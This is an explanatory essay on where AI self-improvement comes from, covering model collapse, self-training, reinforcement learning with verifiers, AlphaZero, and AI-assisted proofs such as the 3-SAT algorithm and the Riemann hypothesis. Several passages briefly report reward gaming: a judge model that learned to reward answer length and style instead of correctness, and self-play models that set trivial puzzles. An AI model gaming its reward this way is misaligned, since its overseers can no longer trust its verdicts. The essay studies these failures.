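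A version of the old limit still holds when the observer's computing time is limited. Finzi and colleagues show that if a short program can undo some processing, and the observer has time to run it, the processing adds at most about the length of that program to the total of structure and apparent randomness. This is because the observer can undo the processing and work with the original. Computing can add more only when its results are hard to trace back to their source, as with the generator.

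The new definitions don't help with the coin under the cup, because data independent of how it landed carry no usable information about the result for any choice of V.

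## When a model learns from its own output, where does the improvement come from?

A language model can write mathematics problems, answer them and train on its own answers, and its exam scores sometimes go up. The data processing inequality seems to rule out this improvement, since the model receives no new information. In other experiments, the same kind of training ruins the model.

### Copies of copies

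Let X be whatever determines the right answers in some task, and let Zₜ be a model after *t* rounds of training. In a closed loop, the model learns only from its own outputs, with no independent signal about what is right. Li and colleagues describe one round as a chain:

X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁

Here Dₜ is the data that the model generates, and Zₜ₊₁ is the model that comes out of training on it. Both steps may use random numbers, but neither has any access to X except through Zₜ. The data processing inequality therefore applies:

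I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ)

The same is true of every later round, so the model's information about its task can stay level or fall but can never rise.

In practice, sampling errors cause a fall, though the inequality doesn't require one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) includes simulations in which each "model" is only an estimate of how often a coin lands heads, based on 100 tosses generated by the previous model. With the bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the first estimate, from 100 real tosses, might be 88%. The second, from 100 tosses simulated at 88%, might be 91%. Nothing pulls the estimates back towards 90%, so they wander. If one batch contains only heads, every later model will produce only heads.

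If *p* is the estimate, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how varied the tosses are. On average, it shrinks by 1% per generation, to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Eventually, tails disappear in 90% of runs and heads disappear in the other 10%.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the same effect, known as model collapse, in language models in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each version of a small model on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that rare material tends to disappear first because generated text seldom contains it.

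In the same year Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the models don't collapse if each generation also trains on the original data. The coin shows why. Suppose every generation uses the 100 real tosses together with all the synthetic ones so far. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the estimate moves less and less. Its variance never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

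times the variance with the real tosses alone. The standard error therefore starts at 3 percentage points and never passes 3.85, however many generations follow. The synthetic tosses no longer do much harm, but an analyst who threw them all away would still have the better estimate.

### A judge with nothing to check against

Li and colleagues hold that a loop can improve only if it includes a signal S from outside, such as the verdict of a proof checker, a test suite or a judge that doesn't change. The limit for each round then becomes

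I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ)

This is their condition I(X;S|D) > 0 applied to each round, with the model in place of the data. The signal determines which of the model's random attempts to keep.

Li and colleagues describe what happened when they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, with no correct criteria to compare them with. The judge assessed other models' replies. It had to infer from each conversation what a good reply should be like (short, for instance, or in a certain format) and then decide whether the reply qualified. The replies stayed the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them after each round of training, until it rejected nearly everything. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible, so nobody reading them one at a time would have noticed the drift. The example illustrates the danger, but it is a single training run and they give no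 figures for it.

The signal needn't be very accurate. Another of their judges scored 1,000 replies 16 times each and was fully consistent on only 24% of them, yet a model trained with it improved, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Random mistakes roughly cancel over thousands of verdicts, but systematic ones add up. In a third project, the correct examples happened to come from a model that writes at length and the incorrect ones from a terser model. The judge learned to reward length and style instead of correctness, while its written reasoning still seemed to be about mathematics.

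Zenil and colleagues compared closed and checked loops on the task of identifying a hidden program. Accuracy under closed self-training stayed almost flat at about 0.54. A loop that chose its own queries and passed the results to an independent verifier found the program every time, after about five rounds on average. All the loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement did not show which of them were improving. Because queries to the hidden program return observations of it, the experiment shows the value of external data at least as much as the value of checking.

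### Up, then down

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a closed loop for 15 rounds. They used a system called R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy of the model, the Questioner, writes problems and earns the most for those on which the other copy, the Solver, agrees with itself about half the time. The Solver then trains towards its own most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. These were the results on 500 problems that the loop hadn't trained on:

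| Round | Right on a single try | Right at least once in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Performance under five other self-training methods also rose, levelled off and declined. Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign by fitting a very small language model to each round's text and measuring how much harder the next round's text was to predict. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The measure can't distinguish a new idea from new nonsense, so it shows only when the material has become repetitive. Their own training loop favours unfamiliar material and stops when the difference stays low. It averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics tests, and adding outside examples raised the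 average by another 2.1 points.

We would expect the decline from the inequality, but the rise is harder to explain. On the same seven tests, the untrained model averaged 42.6% and R-Zero reached 48.9%, although it had no answer key.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information that isn't already in the model, and they describe the improvement it produces as "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding its most probable answer among all possible ones can be extremely hard. Training can do that search in advance and store the result. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

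Suppose a model gets question A right 40% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time and another 30%. With one try at each question, it averages 35%. If it trains until it always gives its most common answer, it will always get A right and B wrong, for an average of 50%. Its score rises by 15 points, although training gave it no new information about either question. It also stops giving the right answer to B, which it used to find within a few tries.

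A score can therefore rise while information falls. The example also suggests that the gains run out because a model can sharpen each answer only once, and later rounds build on any errors it has made permanent. Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of taking the most likely next word at each step, and training models on the chosen answers preserved much of the gain. Their theory requires the original model to give good answers a reasonable probability, although deliberate exploration can relax that requirement.

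A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee lasting improvement either, because it can correctly mark answers to puzzles that no longer teach the model anything. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a model sets itself programming puzzles. Each puzzle gives the model two of three things (a program, its input and its output) and asks for the third. A computer can check the answer by running the program, so the marking doesn't depend on the model's opinion. They had versions of Qwen with 4 to 14 billion parameters write puzzles, and used epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, to estimate how much a second model could learn from them. Puzzles that asked for the missing program had the most learnable structure. Over repeated rounds, though, the amount fluctuated instead of growing,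 while the solver got worse and the puzzles became less varied. Earlier work on the same set-up had found models setting trivial puzzles, such as a program that returns its input unchanged.

### Nine hours of chess

AlphaZero didn't have this problem. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that the chess version was given the rules and began by playing random moves. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised processors. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, drew 839 and lost 6.

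AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, a search program uses these outputs to explore about 800 continuations. The move it selects is usually better than the network's top suggestion because the search has examined some of the consequences. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the search's choice immediately and to predict the result of the finished game more accurately. This in effect compresses a vast amount of earlier calculation into the network, so the next search starts from a better network and searches further ahead.

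R-Zero counts an answer as correct if most attempts agree on it, whereas the rules of chess determine who wins regardless of how the network rates the position. If the network overrates a sacrifice, it will lose games by playing it, and its estimate will fall. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage, which keeps the games informative in a way that Liu and colleagues' puzzles were not.

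Chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules describe the game completely, so a program can simulate any game exactly. It couldn't do that for a negotiation or the effects of a new drug. Even in chess, AlphaZero couldn't learn facts outside the rules through self-play, such as who the world champion was.

### Is a verifier an outside source?

In a summary for a general audience, Li and colleagues describe a verifier as an independent judge whose feedback the model could not produce alone. On this view, the improvement comes from hidden external input, namely the knowledge of whoever wrote the rules of the game or chose the axioms in the proof checker.

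The trouble with this explanation is the amount of input it can account for. Let the verifier be a fixed program of *k* bits that marks candidates the system has generated. Anyone who had the program could work out all its verdicts S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, so together they can't reveal more than the program itself contains:

I(X;S₁,…,Sₙ|Z₀) ≤ k

The limit covers all the rounds together. The rules of chess fit into a program of a few kilobytes, and AlphaZero had all of that information before its first game. It played much better after four hours of training than after one, although it had received nothing new from outside in between. The difference came from the additional calculation it had done and stored.

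For game rules and proof checkers, it is therefore more accurate to say that computation made existing information usable. Other verifiers really do bring something in:

| Verifier | What its verdicts bring in |
|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Nothing beyond the rules themselves |
| Proof checker | Nothing beyond the axioms and rules of proof |
| Answer key for mathematics problems | Another person's results, which the system could in principle work out |
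| Tests that a customer writes for some software | What the customer wants, which the system may have no way to work out |
| Laboratory experiment | Observations of the world |

Answer keys matter in practice because much of the training companies describe as "verified" uses them. A typical public set has about 17,000 problems. If every answer were a whole number below 1,000, the key would hold at most 170,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the key, but a real model may learn a lot from it, and it would be learning from a form of testimony.

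*Odds Law* (2026) proves that when several verifiers all examine the same evidence, no combination of them can be more reliable than the best possible decision based on that evidence. This limit applies to every verifier in the table. For example, ten AI reviewers who read the same clinical report can't find out whether someone mislabelled the samples. For a formal proof, the text and the axioms settle whether the proof is valid, so the best possible decision is always right and the limit doesn't rule out a perfectly reliable verifier.

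Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "external". Li and colleagues require a signal that stays fixed while the model changes. A proof checker stored on the same computer as the model meets that requirement, although nothing comes in from outside. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes rewards based on a model's own confidence, which are limited by what the model already knows and shift as it trains, from a program that checks arithmetic, which stays equally reliable however sophisticated the answers become. The paper describes such checks as a source of "fresh signal drawn from data and computation", which includes both explanations and is probably the fairest description of current training.

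### New abilities or steadier ones?

Most recent gains in machine mathematics and programming come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, a verifier checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model must produce a correct solution before training can reinforce it, training may only make the model more consistent without teaching it anything new.

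Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Trained models did much better with one attempt, but the models they had started from overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts before training than after it. During one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while the share solved within 256 attempts fell, which is the same pattern as in questions A and B.

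Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, as one would expect if those solutions brought in something new.

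Several later experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting points on physics and mathematics. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether the model finished within the limit. When the limit was long enough, the trained models were right more often on problems that both they and their starting points could solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems in that category, only about five still belonged there after Yang retried them or read the solutions.

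But "sharpening" may oversimplify what happens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose single-try score on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition, had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. Sampling that favours answers already probable under the untrained model, which is close to pure sharpening, gave no improvement. They then let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. The score rose to 18.4%. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. One word can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so that part of the ability must have been there already. The later substitutions contributed more, and the untrained model would not normally have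 made those choices.

This kind of training has trouble reaching new problems because a model learns little from problems it almost always fails. A right-or-wrong verdict carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and none if it always fails. The usual training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt fails doesn't change the model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, in each of three rounds. Ordinary training had lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 points on average, but adding this small amount of outside data raised it by 9.8.

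*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a large gain from more detailed rewards. A small model initially produced a particular film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only full success had failed, but with credit for partial success the model learned to produce the quotation almost half the time. Here, too, the verifier supplied information, since a line of film dialogue cannot be deduced and partial credit reveals it piece by piece.

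The best evidence for new abilities comes from experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what was in the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an artificial language with simple rewriting rules, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model long strings to reduce to a single letter and rewarding only the right final letter. On the two hardest of five levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 tries before reinforcement learning, but solved such problems within 16 tries afterward. It had invented shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them.

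The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 tries, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut it had never needed in training. However, much of the difficulty came from the strict limit on answer length. The original model could carry out the individual steps, but writing them all out would have exceeded the limit. The shortcuts were new procedures for reaching results that a reasoner with enough space could have reached without them. They are still a real gain for a reasoner with limited resources, much as a lemma is for mathematicians.

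*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a more practical task, in which a model with 27 billion parameters writes formal specifications for computer programs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of 300 problems it solved within 256 tries per problem from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 tries, so the starting model might have solved some of those 33 with more tries. But the trained model solved more problems in eight tries than the starting model did in 256.

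These results conflict less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning by improving steps that a model can already perform. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about three times in ten quadrillion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed about 37% of the time. The model could already perform every step, so in that sense training only made it more reliable, but it can now often complete a proof that it would almost never have completed before.

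Whether an untrained model can find an answer depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program choosing words at random would eventually write a correct solution, so saying that an untrained model already contains an answer means little without a limit on attempts. Their limit of about a thousand is sensible. At a million attempts a second, the untrained model in the example would need roughly a century to find its proof, and it would also need a proof checker to identify the correct one.

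## What have AI systems discovered by reasoning alone?

In 2026, AI models began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Unlike benchmark problems, these had no known answers, so solving them adds to what people know. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. One gives a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, whereas the textbook method takes about *n*³. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to an article that Torres summarises. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the model solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have failed on more than 3,300 others.

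These results required no measurements, which makes them the best available test of what computation can discover. But proofs also depend on inputs. Mathematicians wrote the text the models trained on, people chose and stated the problems, and someone may have guided the work. The companies also paid for a great deal of computing time. A proof checker already built into the system does not count as another input.

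### "Keep going"

In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and this time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of scripts, tested claims against known zeros of the zeta function and reviewed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound in the same area. Anthropic says the whole effort took 31 million output tokens and that Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going".

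Those messages count as external data because they came from outside, but they contained no mathematics and amounted to a decision to use more computing time.

Another outside input did carry information. Anthropic explains that the subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Reasoning about the zeta function could not have settled that, because whether a theorem is new depends on what people have already written.

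A second Anthropic project shows that the volume of output is a poor measure of how much is new. Anthropic reports that in 11 days Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's last theorem, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so people had already supplied the argument. Computation added a much stronger guarantee that the argument contains no mistakes.

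### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host has *n* possible guests and a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays at home". A guest list satisfies a condition if at least one alternative holds. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies every condition. For 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

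Better algorithms had brought the time down from 2ⁿ to roughly 1.3ⁿ, but every extra guest still multiplied it by a fixed factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this would always be so. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least

2^(cn)

in the worst case. Since 2^(cn) is (2^c)ⁿ, the hypothesis sets a floor under the factor, and the floor is above 1. Fortnow lists some of what theorists built on it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For example, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find the largest group of mutual friends among *n* people in less than exponential time.

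The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time on n variables eventually falls below c^n for any fixed c above 1. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or around ten million words of English prose. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof.

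An OpenAI model had independently reached a similar result, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. For *m* conditions, its algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where each O stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the input. What matters is the fraction log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so that the exponent grows more slowly than *n* itself. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 guests and doesn't fall to one half until there are about 10⁷⁷.

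The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's choice of parameters that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow points out that the algorithm also brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. The results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost that support.

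So the discovery is purely theoretical and doesn't change what computers can do today. It is also the best evidence in this section for discovery by reasoning alone. People contributed the question and the earlier mathematics, and Anthropic reports that they contributed nothing else until the algorithm existed. But Anthropic describes the result's origin in only three sentences and doesn't say whether the model could look up papers during the run.

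In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent of a grid of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is quick to calculate even for large grids, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

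### Alpöge and Claude

People had a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes a passage from Levent Alpöge's announcement, in which he says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. He says he set the direction by combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, then found the setting in the real problem that matched it. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him.

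The argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used for an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting a repeated root as often as it repeats. If mathematicians can build one with a root repeated 50 times at every point they want to count, there are at most 20 such points. Stepanov's method relies on this repetition, called multiplicity, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root.

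Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits this decisive idea to Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes wording that divides the credit more, in which the toy problem led "us" to try chains of theta lifts and Claude suggested the astonishing length.

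Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. The August run is a rough test of that claim, because Claude attempted the same problem with encouragement but no mathematical guidance and got only a partial result. The comparison is imperfect because Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and the model may have improved by then. The timeline also begins with a result from OpenAI's October release that adapts Stepanov's ideas, so one input to the proof came from a rival company's model.

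Still, it makes sense that guidance helped so much, since twenty bits are enough to pick out one approach from a million. An expert can supply those bits in a sentence or two and save a searcher almost all of the work, although the expert may have needed twenty years of study to know which approach to suggest.

The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. That is probably more Lean code than people have written in total, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file compiled and that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepted all of them. A separately written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which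 the main theorems depend and found no errors.

Programs could not do all the checking, because a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used a definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say experts had vetted the definition carefully. Two programs then confirmed that the statement his theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

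| Result | What people supplied | What the model did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the zeta function, August | A request and encouragement | 31 million output tokens, about 60 subagents | A new partial result |
| Fermat's last theorem in Lean | A complete proof in ordinary mathematics | 11 days of largely independent work | 13 million lines of Lean, but no new theorem |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The problem, then help with presentation | 14 million output tokens | A new algorithm |
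| Riemann hypothesis | The approach and expert guidance | Much of the later argument | A new theorem in 17 million lines of Lean |

Every row also depends on generations of published mathematics.

### Borrowed ideas

It can be hard to tell how much a particular proof owes to earlier human work. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained that it didn't properly credit the human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

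The complaint matters beyond manners because readers of a proof that leaves out its sources will credit computation with what people had already worked out. This mistake is easy to make with a trained model, because its weights don't record which papers an idea came from. When Tristan Buckmaster described the progress he and Alpöge had made on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, Fortnow could report in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that they were building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

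Some people conclude that AI systems only recombine human ideas, and there is evidence of borrowing. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 references, which range from Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on satisfiability to a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Two companies' models also refuted the same hypothesis in the same month, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in the literature for anyone who could combine them.

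Taken literally, though, the objection applies to everyone. Every formal proof, including Wiles's, combines known rules, and finding the right combination is usually the hard part. Someone who needs 20 of 100,000 known lemmas in the right order faces about 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. People can also have the existing results without knowing what follows from them. A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters with access to the same literature as Claude still expected one in 2035, according to a comment Mowshowitz quotes. When someone asked Claude itself, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at about 1 in 2,000.

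Much of the relevant literature took the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption, and a model that only repeated what it had read would have done the same. This makes the hypothesis a difficult example for anyone who thinks models can do nothing else.

In an earlier result, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, nor should they. This is a sensible middle position, because a result can build on earlier work and still be new, as it can when a person produces it.

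A better version of the objection is that models can combine existing techniques but can't invent new ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

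Those tasks differ from mathematics because no proof checker can mark a research report. A model whose first attempt at a theorem fails will find out and can try again, as Claude did after 650 ideas. So Epoch's finding is decent evidence about how today's models work when they have to judge their own results, but weak evidence about what a long search can discover when its results are checked.

Fortnow makes a prediction that could test the objection. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that P versus NP "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". Theorists have proved that several broad families of known techniques can't settle the problem, so a solution could hardly be a rearrangement of them. He again advised against expecting a solution soon in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026),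 two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But he also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and failed to imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

An AI system's failure to solve P versus NP wouldn't show much, since people haven't solved it either. A better test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before, say, 1950 and see whether it arrives at ideas people introduced later. Abdulsalam and colleagues could recognise their small model's shortcuts as new because they had written its training data, but no one can do that for a model trained on most of the world's text.

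Specialists can also examine a finished proof for steps without precedent. This is already possible for the 3-SAT proof, of which Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within two days of OpenAI's announcement. If other mathematicians then use one of those steps to solve unrelated problems, it would be unreasonable to keep calling that step a recombination. Marcus says nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the Riemann proof. That was a fair comment two days after the proof's release, but it will be more significant if it is still true in five years.

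### Proofs that nobody understands

Maier reports that nobody can explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who acknowledges that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. Does the proof then count as knowledge, and if so, whose knowledge is it?

Even before machines were involved, people sometimes accepted proofs they did not fully understand. In 1985 Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a difficult manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, and then Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof using Kolmogorov complexity. He has given up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, and accepts them because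 he trusts the authors and others who have read the proofs.

In those cases readers ultimately trust a person who understands the argument, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis they trust a program. That seems a good enough basis for believing the theorem, and arguably a better one than a tired referee's judgment. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, Maier notes, and they no longer need the assumption. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. They could do this without understanding why the hypothesis is true.

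People can't yet extend the method or see what else it might prove. For anyone who thinks of mathematics as a body of explanations, letting people do these things is most of a proof's purpose. OpenAI seems to accept something like this about its own results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and it has asked outside experts to organise groups that will try to understand them.

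None of the usual candidates can be fully credited with this knowledge. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, in which thousands of mathematicians affirmed that credit and responsibility belong to people. He told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. Alpöge takes responsibility but can't answer every question, and Claude had some of the ideas but can't take responsibility. It is more natural to credit mathematicians as a group with knowing that the hypothesis is true, since they have the proof, the checkers and the experience to know how far to trust them. Hexagon, the preprint server that carries Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT, requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand, and Anthropic answered "some parts".

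A computer-checked proof can also mislead people about what they know. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for which the company released both a written argument and a Lean proof. The two don't correspond, so even if the Lean proof is valid, it gives no reason to believe the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

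Understanding his proof will take a lot more reasoning, but no new observations. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three companies' models. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

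## Are there truths that no amount of computation can reach?

If the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms mathematicians already accept, a long enough search will find a proof. But for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, some truths about whole numbers don't follow from them, and a search from those axioms won't prove these truths however long it runs. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931, and Alan Turing found a closely related limit on computers five years later.

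### Programs that never stop

The halting problem is to tell, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but not for one that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether that program stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Godel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) gives a short proof. It numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines F(N) by what program N does when given the input N. If the program stops with a number, F(N) is that number plus one, and if it never stops, F(N) is zero. Anyone with a reliable test for halting could write a program that calculates F. Call that program's number M. On the input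 M, it would have to output F(M), which is by definition one more than program M outputs on M. This is impossible, so no reliable test for halting can exist.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether any given text is a valid proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, is that no consistent formal system containing even a small amount of arithmetic is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, complete systems exist for whole numbers with addition alone and for Euclidean geometry, but not for whole numbers with both addition and multiplication.

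The theorem follows from Turing's result in a few steps:

1. Suppose a formal system settles, for every program, whether it stops, and never gets the answer wrong.
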